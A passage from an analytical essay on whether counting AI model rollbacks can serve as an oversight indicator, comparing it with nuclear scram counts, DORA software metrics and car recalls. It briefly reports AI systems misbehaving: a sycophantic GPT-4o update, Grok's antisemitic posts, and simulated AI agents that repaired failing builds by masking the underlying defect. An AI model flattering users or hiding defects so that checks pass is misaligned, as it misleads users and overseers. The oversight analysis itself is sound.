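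But one reversal shows only that the developer acted once. It may have acted because users had been complaining for days or a regulator had set a deadline. A careless developer also has more chances to look responsive, because it releases more defects that it can then reverse. With a p of 0.60 and the same d and r as Developer A, a company making 20 updates a year would expect nearly ten reversals and would still leave six times as many defects in place as Developer A.

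For a single event, the poor-assurance reading deserves more weight at first, because the defect did reach users, while a claim that the company responded well needs evidence from the timeline. Neither reading can be used to compare companies' totals unless the overseer has some reason to think d and r are similar across the companies.

Nuclear reactors come closer to meeting that condition. For automatic scrams, d and r are both near 1, so the number of scrams mostly reflects how often something disturbed the plant. A model rollback is more like a manual scram. It depends on someone's judgement, because no instrument automatically restores an earlier chatbot when flattery passes a set limit.

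### Choosing a denominator

A developer that releases more often has more chances to fail, so an overseer will want to divide the count by some measure of activity. Doing so adjusts only for n. Developers A and B both have a rate of 8.1% per update, so the rate distinguishes them no better than the count did.

Named releases are the easiest denominator for outsiders to count, since companies announce new models. But there are few of them, they vary greatly in size, and the developer decides what gets a name, so it could lower its reversal rate by giving version numbers to trivial changes. Many faults also arrive in unnamed updates. For example, OpenAI didn't proactively announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

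Dividing rollbacks by the number of updates comes closer to measuring how often a change goes wrong, which is what the overseer wants to know. But updates are easy to split, and splitting them can lower the rate. A developer with one rollback in five updates has a rate of 20%. If it had released the same work in 50 smaller updates and rolled back the faulty one, the rate would be 2%, although users would have received the same fault.

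Splitting an update into smaller ones also has an honest purpose. Harvey, in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, advises software teams to make each change as small as possible, because small changes are easier to understand and to recover from. If OpenAI had released the changes in the GPT-4o update one at a time, the flattery might have become obvious when the company added a particular change to the earlier ones, and it could have removed that change and kept the rest. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that a developer with many small updates is manipulating its reversal rate, but it would still be unfair to compare that rate with the rate of a developer that makes a few large updates.

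The number of updates can also grow when no one is trying to manipulate a rate. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports such growth at Spotify, which reviewed its quality controls as a result. If a company doubles its changes and the number of failures stays the same, its failure rate halves, though users encounter as many failures as before.

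Repairs can inflate the denominator as well. In *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, Alenezi (2026) simulated software teams that adopt AI tools and found that AI-generated code made a team with weak engineering practices deploy more often, but the entire increase was unplanned rework. Suppose a developer makes 20 planned updates, two of which fail, and then 10 more to repair the damage. If the overseer counts the repairs as updates, the developer's failure rate falls from 10% to 6.7%, even though the failures made those repairs necessary.

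User-hours, the total time people spend using a model, are a misleading basis for a reversal rate, even though they resemble a reactor's critical hours and splitting updates doesn't affect them. Every hour of operation gives a reactor another chance of a disturbance, whereas a defect in a hosted model is the same defect for everyone who uses it. Suppose two companies have equally good checks and two reversals each in a year, but one has 500 million weekly users and the other has 5 million. If the average user spends an hour a week with the model, the larger company has 26 billion user-hours in a year and the smaller one 260 million. The larger company's rate would be a hundred times lower only because it has more users.

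A developer could also increase its user-hours by adding the model to a product that people keep open all day. Outsiders can't check the figure, and it becomes hard to define once automated agents account for much of the use. User-hours are better suited to estimating harm, where the number of people exposed to a fault matters.

The number of updates is the best of these denominators for judging pre-release assurance, but only if the overseer defines "update" in advance, excludes repairs from the count, and reports the raw numbers beside the rate.

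### When there are too few updates for a rate

The scram indicator's minimum of 2,400 critical hours is a useful model for handling small denominators. Below that minimum, the industry guideline, NEI (2013), replaces the value with "N/A". The public table in the NRC's *PI Summary* has a code for insufficient data, so readers can tell a missing value from a good one.

The NRC explained in 2000 that it chose 2,400 hours because below this level a single shutdown can push a reactor over the first threshold. One shutdown gives a value above 3.0 when the reactor has run for less than 7,000 ÷ 3, or about 2,333 hours, and 2,400 is a round number just above that.

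The same reasoning works for software updates. If an overseer planned to look more closely at any developer whose rollback rate exceeded 10%, a single rollback would put any developer with fewer than 10 updates over the threshold. The minimum denominator should therefore be 10 updates. For a threshold of 5% it should be 20, and for 2% it should be 50.

GPT-4o, with one rollback in five major updates, would not have qualified. Its observed rate is 20%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. If the true chance of a rollback were 0.5% per update, the chance of seeing at least one in five updates would be 2.5%. If it were 72%, the chance of seeing no more than one would also be 2.5%.

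| Rollbacks and updates | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 5 | 0% | 0% to 52% |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
| 1 in 6 | 17% | 0.4% to 64% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 10 in 50 | 20% | 10% to 34% |

The interval for a developer with no rollbacks in five updates overlaps most of GPT-4o's, so these records give almost no reason to rank one above the other. The interval for one rollback in 10 updates is also very wide. The nuclear rule prevents a single event from triggering a response, but it doesn't make the estimated rate precise.

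Even the denominator of five is doubtful. OpenAI didn't make clear whether the April update was one of the five or a sixth, which is why the table includes one in six. The five were also only the major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, and "major" was OpenAI's own description. GPT-4o also attracts attention because of its rollback, and a rate calculated for a model chosen for that reason will tend to be too high, because the count must include at least one rollback. A fair estimate would include every comparable model, whether or not its developer ever rolled it back.

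### Change failure rate and recovery time

Software engineers have measured something similar for more than a decade. DORA, a Google research programme that began as the company DevOps Research and Assessment, surveys people who build software about how often they release changes and how often those changes fail. Three of its current measures relate to reversals, and Harvey writes that they suit teams building large language models as well as those building banking software.

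The change failure rate is the share of deployments that require immediate intervention, typically a rollback or a quick repair (a "hotfix"). The failed deployment recovery time is how long it takes to recover from such a deployment. The deployment rework rate is the share of deployments that a team had not planned but made because of an incident in live use.

Because the change failure rate includes quick repairs, a developer can't lower it by patching a fault and leaving the model in place. In the four-term model it corresponds roughly to p × d, provided that the developer acts on every defect it detects. Developer A's rate would be 9% and Developer B's 18%, so this measure would distinguish the two companies, which a count of reversals cannot do. It would still understate Developer B's true p of 30%, because undetected defects don't lead to repairs or reversals. If Developer B ignored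 the known defects that didn't lead to a reversal, its recorded rate would probably fall to 8.1%, the same as its reversal rate.

Recovery time is close to exposure time, but exposure time always starts at release, while recovery time can start later. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) asked respondents how long they generally take to restore service after a change has degraded it. When a release crashes a server, the degradation is immediate and obvious. A chatbot that has become too agreeable may seem to be working normally, so a team might start counting only when complaints arrive.

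DORA has changed its definitions several times. According to Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, the change failure rate didn't correlate significantly with the other measures in 2014, its first year, and the researchers left it out of their definition of performance. In 2023 they restricted recovery time to failures caused by a software change, which excluded events such as a data-centre outage. They added the rework rate in 2024. Figures from different years may therefore measure different things.

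#### Recent findings

Nearly 5,000 people answered the 2025 survey. The most common change failure rate was between 8% and 16%, reported by 26% of respondents, and about 38% reported a higher one. While 57% said they usually recover within a day, about 15% need more than a week. Nearly half said that more than 16% of their deployments were unplanned repairs. By these standards, failed releases are ordinary. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update lasted five to six days, which would be a slower recovery than most, although a change in personality is harder to diagnose than an outage.

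Benchmarks vary greatly by source. DX, a company that sells measurement tools to engineering departments, uses an industry benchmark of 4% for the change failure rate. DX's *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report* found that the rate at many organisations now moves by as much as three percentage points in either direction. But more than 80% of DORA's respondents reported a rate above 4%. An overseer who used 4% as the threshold would flag most of the software industry, far more companies than with a threshold of 16%.

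DORA also found that teams that adopt more AI release more, and that their releases are less stable. It doesn't treat instability as a necessary result of speed, since the best teams in its survey do well on both. Alenezi's simulation suggests that relative increases in failures can mislead. AI-generated code raised the change failure rate by 7.9 percentage points in a team with weak engineering practices and by 1.5 points in a team with strong ones. The stronger team started from a much lower rate, so its relative increase was larger (84% against 34%), and an overseer who looked only at percentage growth would have investigated it instead of the weaker team.

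DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) recommends the change failure rate as part of an early warning system for companies that adopt AI, a use similar to that of a risk indicator. But DORA had cautioned in its 2025 report that its measures show what is happening but not why.

#### Criticisms

The survey data may be unreliable. Derek Jones, who blogs about evidence in software engineering, says that most of the hundreds of people he has asked for data had none, and he suspects that many answers behind the early DORA research were guesses. He says he has no experience in this branch of software work, but the few practitioners he had spoken to weren't using the measures, partly because they lacked the data. A frontier developer should be able to provide more reliable data, since it knows when it changed its own servers.

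Automatic data collection raises its own problems of definition. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking* (2026) uses public records of software builds but does not count a failed build as a failed change, because a build can fail before anything reaches users. If an overseer of AI developers counted a candidate model that failed an offline evaluation as a failed release, it would make the mistake this paper avoids and penalise a company for a check that worked.

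Managers have also misused the measures. According to DX's *How to Misuse & Abuse DORA Metrics*, Bryan Finster promoted them at a large company and then learned that some teams were spending two days a month gathering the numbers, while directors used them to compare teams. Harvey warns against turning the measures into goals and against comparing very different applications, and recommends that a team compare itself with its own past. This advice is inconvenient for an overseer who wants to know which of several companies needs attention, but it is reasonable, because a company's public visibility and its definition of an update probably change less from year to year than they differ between companies.

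Automation can also hide failures. In Alenezi's simulation, AI agents that repaired failing builds sometimes masked the underlying defect, and in the team with strong practices they let more defects reach users. Reliably detecting the simulated effect of AI on stability took about 50 teams, and there are far fewer frontier developers. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but real data would hardly be easier to interpret.

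A more basic problem is that average recovery times are poorly suited to making decisions or following trends in incidents, as Davidovič showed in *Incident Metrics in SRE* using simulations and statistical analysis at Google. One reason is that a few incidents can last far longer than the rest. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) illustrates this with two imaginary distributions of incident length. An incident of 100 minutes is practically impossible under one of them, and about 42 orders of magnitude more likely under the other, which has a long tail.

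The exposure times in the cases above show how unstable an average can be. For Grok's antisemitic posts, the GPT-4o update, Gemini's images and the three Claude Code faults, the mean is about 13 days if the GPT-4o defect lasted five or six days. If the defect is sycophancy in general, which lasted about 130 days, the mean rises to 34 days. The median rises less, from about 10 days to 18. With only six incidents, the full list of durations is as easy to publish as either average, and it shows which incident causes the difference.

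## Testing whether counting would discourage reversals

A developer that knows its reversals are recorded has a new reason not to make them, but overseers who use any of these measures assume that counting does not change developers' behavior. The nuclear industry has raised the same objection to counting scrams since at least 1985, and the regulator tested a different way of counting them.

### When a developer reverses

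Suppose a developer has found a defect in a model it has already released. If it follows its own interests, it will reverse the release when

sL + qF > c + k

The left side contains the developer's reasons to reverse. L is the harm the defect will do if left in place, and s is the share of that harm the developer bears, for example through lost customers or lawsuits. F is the penalty the developer would face if others found out it had left the defect in place, and q is the chance that they find out. On the right side, c is the developer's loss from reversing, including any good changes that disappear along with the bad one, and k is its loss from being counted, such as the extra scrutiny or bad publicity from one more entry on the record.

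In a simple example, s = 1, c = 2 and qF = 0, in any common unit, such as millions of dollars. If nobody counts reversals, k is 0 and the developer reverses whenever the harm exceeds 2. That is also the best decision for everyone, provided that c covers all the costs of reversing. If k is 1, the developer reverses only when the harm exceeds 3, so defects with harm between 2 and 3 stay in place only because of the count. Raising qF to 1 removes the distortion, because the expected penalty for leaving a defect in place then equals the cost of being counted.

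Solving the inequality for L shows that the developer reverses when the harm exceeds (c + k − qF) ÷ s. The table keeps c at 2 and also shows a developer that bears only half of the harm.

| Situation | Bears all the harm (s = 1) | Bears half the harm (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No count, no penalty | 2 | 4 |
| Count (k = 1), no penalty | 3 | 6 |
| Count, expected penalty of 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Count, expected penalty of 2 | 1 | 2 |

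Even without a count, the developer that bears half the harm leaves too many defects in place, and the count makes this worse by twice as much as it does for the other developer. An expected penalty of 1 cancels the effect of the count for both developers. A penalty of 2 is needed to make the developer that bears half the harm act as if it bore all of it. That penalty would be too high for the other developer, which would then undo some updates that do more good than harm.

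The penalty F works only through its expected value, so its effect depends heavily on detection. F must be 2 to give an expected penalty of 1 if outsiders discover half of all unreversed defects, and 20 if they discover one in twenty. For a defect that users rarely notice, such as mild flattery, an overseer would need either very large penalties or a better way to detect it.

The count also affects reversals with a low c more than those with a high c. A rollback with a c of 20 would require harm above 21 instead of 20, which will rarely change the decision. Deleting a faulty line from a system prompt might have a c of 0.1, and the required harm would then rise elevenfold, from 0.1 to 1.1. A developer under this pressure would still reverse very harmful changes, but it might stop making small corrections.

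k also varies between reversals. If the overseer uses thresholds, most of the consequences come from the reversal that takes the developer over one. A reactor with 8,000 critical hours in a year crosses the threshold at its fourth scram, so only that scram has large formal consequences. Staff may still feel that every scram counts against them if their managers treat each one as a failure, which is what worried the nuclear industry.

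### The industry's letter of 1989

American nuclear utilities evaluate their own plants and set common goals through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). On 8 September 1989, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to James Taylor, the acting head of the NRC's staff, to object to how the agency used performance indicators. Taylor forwarded the letter to the commissioners with a proposed reply (Taylor 1989, *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*).

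Pate wrote that the industry had to reduce unnecessary scrams without ever losing a necessary one. If plant staff came to see any scram as a bad mark, an operator might hesitate to start a necessary one, and technicians might make riskier adjustments or calibrations. Counting could therefore affect automatic scrams too, if somebody set the equipment to trip less readily. INPO objected most strongly to the NRC's tracking of manual scrams, and it did not publish manual scram data itself.

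To show that the NRC was applying pressure, INPO had reviewed 61 recent assessments of plants. It found that 37 mentioned unplanned automatic scrams, and that the assessments of plants with high scram rates typically stated or implied that the number should come down. One from August 1989 noted that two reactors had tripped 16 times, up from seven in the previous period, and concluded that the plant's efforts to reduce trips seemed ineffective. This is good evidence that plants were under pressure, but not that the pressure changed what operators did.

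As evidence of that effect, Pate cited "a number of events" since early 1988 in which operators had been slow to scram a reactor manually. He conceded that nobody could directly attribute the delays to the NRC, but added that the agency had emphasised scram trends at most of the plants concerned. This is weak evidence, because 61% of all the assessments in INPO's review mentioned scrams, so most plants in almost any group would have had such an assessment. INPO would have needed to show that slow manual scrams were more common at plants where the NRC had emphasised scram trends than at other plants.

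The letter's best evidence about behaviour concerned maintenance at one plant. The NRC's regional office had pressed the plant to reduce its backlog of repair orders, and staff became reluctant to file new ones. INPO's visiting evaluators then found that an exceptionally large share of the equipment faults they identified were missing from the plant's repair system. This is a single case described by an organisation with a case to make, but it shows how a backlog can look better because staff are recording fewer faults. Filing a repair order is in some ways closer to an AI developer's decision about a rollback or withdrawal than an emergency shutdown is, since nobody has to act within seconds and an unrecorded fault may stay hidden for a long time.

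Pate also compared reactor operators with pilots, arguing that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not press flight crews to keep to their schedules and the NRC should not press operators to keep reactors running. He quoted Jerome Lederer, a former director of safety at NASA, who blamed the deaths of many early airmail pilots on a post office that had to prove to Congress that the service was reliable.

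INPO accepted counting scrams and had encouraged utilities to set goals for reducing automatic ones. It wrote with some pride that the number per reactor had fallen by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988. It wanted the NRC to adopt the industry's set of indicators, stop publishing manual scrams and remove all mention of indicators from plant assessments. INPO's principle was that indicators should go to senior executives, who could keep them in perspective for the control room. But its proposals would also have left the industry in charge of measuring its own performance.

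Utilities had other reasons to avoid scrams. INPO estimated in 1988 that fewer scrams, better thermal efficiency and less waste were together saving the industry $900 million a year. An operator would have felt some pressure to keep a reactor running even if the NRC had never published a figure. In the inequality, c was already high, and the NRC added k to it.

State regulators were also adding to k. Several of those who set electricity prices had introduced or were considering schemes that tied a utility's rate of return to its indicator values. According to Pate, the NRC shared INPO's concern about these schemes. An overseer of AI developers would have the same problem, because once a count of reversals is public, insurers, investors and large customers can attach consequences to it that the overseer never intended.

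In the proposed reply, Taylor's staff disagreed that they were using the indicators inappropriately and wrote that INPO's examples were "not indicative of widespread misuse". But because so many organisations used the numbers and could misread them, the staff agreed to reaffirm the agency's 1988 policy on indicators and to issue clearer guidance. The commissioners had approved that policy on condition that only senior managers used the indicators, and used them carefully. Taylor did not mention the slow shutdowns in the memo to the commissioners, so the exchange did not settle whether operators had been hesitating.

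### The vote of 2000

The NRC faced the question again when it designed the oversight system it still uses. The new system set fixed thresholds for the scram count and made the response nearly automatic, which made k more predictable and, for a plant close to a threshold, probably larger. The count included both manual and automatic scrams. On 13 March 2000, less than three weeks before the system was due to start, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) asked the commissioners to exclude manual scrams so that the indicator would not discourage operators from shutting a reactor down.

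The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000) shows that all five commissioners voted to start on time with manual scrams included, and wanted staff to review the matter afterwards.

The chairman, Richard Meserve, wrote that any scram, manual or automatic, indicates a challenge to a plant's safety systems. Excluding manual scrams would also have meant adjusting the thresholds at the last minute. He noted that the industry seemed divided, and that NEI's representative had not raised the matter at a public meeting a few days before the letter.

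Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield was surprised by the letter because he had asked about manual scrams a year earlier. Representatives of the NRC staff, NEI and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that follows nuclear safety, had all agreed then that manual and automatic scrams posed equivalent risk, and none had worried about side effects. Merrifield had since discussed it with many plant managers, who hadn't raised that concern either. He also thought that bypassing the formal procedure for changing an indicator would damage public confidence in the NRC's independence.

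Merrifield's conversations are the closest thing to evidence in the voting record. They carry some weight because plant managers had an interest in getting manual scrams removed from the count and could easily have complained. But managers don't operate the controls, and few would tell a commissioner unprompted that their operators might hesitate in an emergency.

Commissioner Nils Diaz voted with the others but took the worry more seriously. He had argued for several years that the NRC should not restrict operators' safety actions "by just the counting of manual scrams". He wanted the agency to focus on what caused an operator to shut down the reactor. He also wanted it to tell plants that they were responsible for acting safely whatever the indicators showed, and that it would consider their safety actions, "or lack thereof", when evaluating them.

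Diaz's two proposals change different terms of the inequality. Looking at causes lowers k, because a well-judged scram counts little against the plant once inspectors understand the reason for it. Holding plants responsible for failing to act raises F. Neither proposal required a new definition of a scram, but the NRC and the industry spent the next two years discussing one.

Commissioner Edward McGaffigan remarked that some inspectors stationed at plants were concerned that watching the control room was no longer a separate part of the inspection programme and that they would have to fit it into their general checks. This bears on q because an inspector in the control room is the outsider most likely to notice an operator hesitating.

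### The pilot of replacement indicators

After senior managers from the NRC and the industry met on 28 March 2000, a joint working group refined two replacement indicators that the industry had proposed. The main one would have counted "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead of scrams. For the test, the NRC defined such a shutdown as any unplanned action in response to abnormal conditions that took a reactor from critical to shut down within 15 minutes. Both inserting the control rods and adding boron, which absorbs neutrons, would count. The second indicator covered shutdowns in which the plant also lost its normal means of removing heat.

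The main replacement seems unlikely to have reassured a nervous operator. It avoided the word "scram", but it would still have counted emergency shutdowns done by hand. The 15-minute limit might even have given operators a new temptation to shut down more slowly, because a slower shutdown would not have counted.

The test ran for six months from October 2000 at volunteer plants. The NRC refers to 13 pilot plants but lists only 12, with 21 reactors in total. The reactors included three at Palo Verde and two each at Diablo Canyon, Salem and Vogtle. The NRC (2002) reported the results against five criteria it had set beforehand.

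| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the new and old main indicators count the same events? | Yes in the pilot, with the same eight scrams; but the new one would probably have missed 13 of the industry's 92 scrams in 2000 |
| Are the two indicators for loss of normal heat removal comparable? | The new one found two events, close to the 2.42 expected from past rates; the old one found none, though it should have found both |
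| Can plants report the data accurately without much clarification? | No; a simple clarification would have captured 6 of the 13 missed scrams, but the group found no simple wording for the other 7 |
| Does the new indicator reduce unintended consequences without adding others? | Not shown |
| Does the reporting burden stay about the same? | Mostly; one of two necessary clarifications could have increased it |

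Eight scrams were too few to compare the definitions. If the replacement misses 14% of scrams, as the figures for 2000 suggest, it would still have about a 30% chance of catching all of a random eight, so a perfect match in the pilot was quite possible despite the gap. The NRC found the gap only because its staff also went through a year of event reports from the whole industry. An overseer testing a definition of "rollback" should likewise apply it to a list of past cases, because a trial of a few months would produce hardly any new ones.

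The NRC kept the existing scram indicator because it judged that the replacements would miss events, be complicated to repair, and probably make unintended consequences more likely. The pilot did lead to one change, a clearer definition of "loss of normal heat removal" that the working group had tested and that was included in the industry's reporting guideline from January 2002.

The pilot compared definitions and could not have measured whether operators hesitated. The NRC still assessed the participating plants with the old indicator and applied no thresholds to the new one, so operators had the same reason as before to avoid a manual scram. The data also covered only shutdowns that happened, while the worry was about shutdowns that should have happened but didn't, or that happened late.

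The fourth criterion was the one that mattered for the original complaint. The NRC settled it by reasoning from the definitions, noting that an operator who would avoid a manual scram under the existing indicator would have the same motive under the new one. This was a sound reason to reject the replacement, but it did not show that the motive had no effect, so the pilot does not prove that counting is harmless.

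A direct test would have needed a record of when conditions first warranted a shutdown and when the operator acted. Researchers could then have compared delays at plants just below a threshold with delays at plants with no recorded scrams. They could also have collected similar data in training simulators, where instructors control the timing of each fault.

### Scrams with complications

The indicator for lost heat removal continued to cause trouble, and in 2007 the NRC replaced it with "unplanned scrams with complications", which counts scrams that happen under degraded plant conditions. According to Riti, the old indicator had an ambiguous definition, plants reported it inconsistently, and people were concerned about its effect on operators' decisions, so the worry about hesitation had evidently continued after the pilot.

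This indicator does little to change an operator's incentives for a straightforward manual scram, which still counts against the plant as much as it did before. A scram with complications counts under both this indicator and the general one, so the indicator could encourage prompt action if waiting makes complications more likely. But it was hard to define well. The NRC could not link it to the estimated risk of core damage, as it had for the general scram count, so it set a single threshold to identify plants that were unusual for the industry.

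In April 2026 NEI proposed abolishing the indicator. Riti argues that it only relabels scrams already in the general count, and that the NRC inspects every unplanned scram anyway. The indicator also takes up a good deal of effort. Of the eight formal questions about indicator definitions that plants had submitted since 2022, four were about this one. Differences between plant designs, such as the passive safety systems in newer reactors, make its criteria even harder to apply fairly.

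NEI had first raised the idea in November 2025, when NRC staff told a public meeting that reviewing such indicators would be one of their next tasks. But *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) records only that the agency acknowledged receiving the proposal on 23 April. The status of the industry's white papers was still an item for discussion on 23 July (NRC, *Public Meeting Agenda*, 2026). It is not clear whether the agency has decided since.

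In 2000, NEI wanted manual scrams removed from the general count because counting them might make operators hesitate. In 2026, it presented the same count, manual scrams included, as sufficient and did not repeat the objection. This suggests that hesitation had not become a pressing problem for the plants in those 26 years. The evidence is only moderately strong, because criticising the count would have undermined NEI's case for relying on it.

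### Whether operators did delay

The slow shutdowns Pate mentioned are the only reported delays in this exchange, and his letter gave no times for them. Neither the commissioners in 2000 nor the NRC in its pilot results cited any measurement of how long operators took to act.

Long-term data offer some indirect evidence. The fall in yearly scrams since the early 2000s could reflect either fewer disturbances or more hesitation. If hesitation explained much of the fall, more faults should have developed into dangerous situations. The NRC separately counts accident precursors, which are events and equipment failures that its analysts judge to have brought a plant closer to core damage. Their yearly number fell by about 60% over the same 25 years.

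This makes widespread, harmful hesitation unlikely, but the evidence has limits. Some precursors begin with a scram, so a fall in scrams will partly explain a fall in precursors. Better equipment can also reduce both numbers even as operators become slightly slower to scram. Most importantly, INPO feared a single missed scram that ended in core damage, and yearly totals can look excellent right up to the year that happens.

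A second count of this kind would help in overseeing AI developers. If reversals fell and an independent record of harm fell with them, an overseer could be fairly confident that developers had not just become reluctant to reverse releases. The nearest equivalents now are incident databases, which depend mostly on press reports and so tend to miss faults that users don't notice.

### How far the comparison with reactors holds

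For a count, the most important similarity between a manual scram and a rollback is that each is a costly protective step that reveals a problem, so a person who wants a clean record can be tempted to wait and hope the problem goes away. The repair orders that INPO's evaluators found missing are a reminder that ordinary, conscientious staff can respond to this kind of pressure.

But a reactor operator gains much less by waiting than a developer does. If conditions get worse, the equipment shuts the reactor down automatically, and that scram counts as much as a manual one. Suppose the equipment would trip the reactor anyway in four out of five cases. Waiting then avoids a scram in only one case out of five, so its expected benefit is a fifth of k. Nothing rolls a chatbot back automatically, so a developer that leaves a defect in place avoids all of k unless somebody forces it to act.

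One reason to count manual and automatic scrams together is that if only automatic scrams counted, as in INPO's published figures, an operator could keep its record clean by shutting the reactor down just before the equipment did. That might improve safety by encouraging early action, but the count would miss many of the disturbances it was meant to capture. Similarly, a count of AI reversals that left out voluntary ones would reward developers for acting before a government ordered them to, but would provide almost no information about their pre-release checks.

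Operators also have much less discretion. They hold individual licences, and written emergency procedures specify which conditions require a shutdown. An operator who follows the procedure has a complete defence if a manager complains about the shutdown, and one who ignores it faces personal consequences. By contrast, no outside rule specified how much flattery would require OpenAI to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o. The people who made that decision were also responsible for the product's growth.

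The harm is also shared differently. An operator who lets a reactor get out of control is in the building, and the utility could lose a plant worth billions of dollars, so s is large for both. Most of the harm from a sycophantic chatbot falls on its users, so s is probably much smaller for the developer.

Nuclear plants can hardly conceal a scram. Federal rules require them to report any unplanned activation of a critical reactor's protection system, and the NRC inspects after every unplanned scram. NRC staff proposed cutting inspection hours but planned to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating site. These inspectors may also notice a problem that should have led to a scram. Few outsiders could notice that an AI developer had decided against a rollback.

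The NRC also tracks what an operator might do instead of a scram. Reducing a reactor's power without shutting it down is often the correct response to a fault, but it could also be a way to avoid being counted. A separate indicator therefore covers unplanned power changes of more than 20%. Whether an event crosses that threshold can still be disputed. Benney describes a case at the Hatch plant in which power stabilised just short of a 20% reduction after a fault, and operators then held it between roughly 78% and 82%. The industry's position was that the later drift should not make the event count. For an AI developer, the equivalent of reducing power is a mitigation, which a count of reversals alone would not register.

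Nearly all of these differences make a developer easier to discourage than a reactor operator, so the NRC's long record of counting manual scrams without obvious harm is only weak evidence that an overseer could safely count rollbacks. The record shows that counting a protective act can work where rules require the act, equipment backs it up and inspectors are on site. An overseer of AI developers cannot yet rely on any of these conditions.

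One difference in favour of counting is that prominent AI reversals are already very public. An entry in an overseer's table would hardly have affected Google's decision to pause Gemini's generation of images of people. Counting is more likely to discourage small corrections that would otherwise go unnoticed, because k could easily be the largest deterrent the developer faces.

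## Using evidence from product recalls

Like a rollback, a product recall shows that a fault reached customers and that somebody acted on it. Recalls are far more common than AI rollbacks and withdrawals, and researchers have often measured what happened after them. The best data are on cars, because the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has a record of every vehicle safety recall since 1966.

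### Whether recalls predict later quality

Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (2013), followed 27 car makes in the United States from 1995 to 2011. For each year, they divided the number of cars a make recalled by its sales in the previous year. They compared changes in this figure with changes in reliability one year later, and in injuries and recalls two years later. They measured reliability with J.D. Power's Initial Quality Study, in which owners report problems after 90 days. The injury data covered only accidents caused by vehicle faults.

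Car makes tended to improve after large recalls. When recall size rose by one standard deviation, a make had about 0.27 to 0.42 fewer recalls two years later, compared with an average of 7.3 a year. It also had about 4 to 7 fewer injuries per million cars sold, compared with an average of 70. These effects are small given that one standard deviation is a very large increase, equal to about four years of sales. Better reliability accounted for only about 13% of the effect on injuries. Some of the rest may have come from repairs that fixed the defects in recalled cars.

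The improvement in reliability was clear only among brands that consumers had rated poorly. Kalaignanam and colleagues suggest that a good reputation protects a company from criticism after a recall, which leaves it with less reason to change. If this also holds for AI, an overseer shouldn't assume that a popular developer will learn more from a rollback than an unpopular one.

All these results concern the size of recalls. The number of recalls, which is closer to what an overseer of AI developers would count, was nearly uninformative. Its correlation with reliability in the same year was −0.15, or about 2% of the variation, and its correlation with injuries was zero. These are raw correlations, and the researchers did not divide the number of recalls by sales or by the number of models, so a better-designed count might be somewhat more informative.

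Research on medical devices also suggests that firms learn from recalls. Thirumalai and Sinha (2011), as summarised by Kalaignanam and colleagues, found that firms had fewer recalls as they gained experience with them. But these firms may have learned either to make better devices or to avoid recalling bad ones. The car study can partly rule out the second explanation because it also measured injuries.

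#### Ford's record year

Ford issued 153 recalls in 2025, covering nearly 13 million vehicles (Accardi, *Ford Sets A Record For Most Recalls Ever Issued*). General Motors set the previous record of 77 in 2014 (Morris, 2025). Chrysler came second in 2025 with 53 (FOX 9, *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year*).

Ford said that it had become more aggressive about finding defects and that its cars had not become worse. Some evidence supports this. An agreement with NHTSA required Ford to audit its old repairs, and the audit found many software updates that had not been installed correctly. When Ford reached 100 recalls, Kelley Blue Book reported that more than a third of them stemmed from the audit. *Ford is Celebrating Huge Quality Strides* (Conway, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in the Initial Quality Study.

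However, the audit doesn't explain the whole count. Even if it had led to a third of the 153 recalls, Ford would still have had about 102 without it, nearly twice as many as Chrysler. The repeated recalls also show that Ford's earlier repairs had failed. *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company recalled more than 387,000 vehicles for a second time in June 2026. *Ford Hit 13.5 Million Recalls This Year* (Carscoops, 2026) puts Ford's recalls for the year at 13.5 million vehicles by July, more than in all of 2025.

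Both sets of figures can be right because they describe different cars. The quality survey covers the first 90 days of ownership, while the June recall covered cars built between 2012 and 2020. Ford's new cars may have improved while it was still finding defects in old ones. In the four-term model, the audit raised the chance of detection (d), and many of the defects it found dated from years when the chance of shipping a defect (p) may have been higher. If an overseer ordered an AI developer to search its past releases for faults, the count could rise in the same way, and the rise would not mean that the developer's checks had recently become worse.

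### Why firms delay recalls

Investors give car makers a reason not to recall first. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) describes a study of 3,117 car recalls from 1966 to 2013, 73% of which came in clusters. On average, a cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first. The share price of the company that recalled first fell up to 67% more than the share prices of those that followed. The penalty for going first also grew with the time since the last cluster.

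This is good evidence that firms have a motive to wait, but weaker evidence that they actually wait. Clusters of recalls can also form because several companies bought the same faulty part, or because one company's recall prompts others to check their own cars. An overseer would welcome those checks.

Customers may react differently from investors. *Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) used NHTSA data from 2010 to 2015 to examine how companies' share prices and sales changed around recalls. Waiting until after a competitor's recall helped a company, but each further delay helped less. Recalling first helped sales, and a long wait between reporting a defect and offering a solution hurt the company. The cost of a recall also seems to depend on the country. *The Impact of Product Recall Announcements on Stock Market Reaction* found, from only 29 announcements, that Chinese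 listed companies lost more than American ones.

A firm can start delaying a recall before it knows exactly what is wrong. *Before It's Too Late* presents a mathematical model of a profit-maximising manufacturer and tests it on data from the car industry. In the model, a firm considers delaying when it notices the defect early, when media coverage of a recall would hurt sales badly, and when its profit margin is high relative to the cost of the recall. Such a firm also puts less effort into investigating the defect, and even less when the defect is more likely to lead to a recall.

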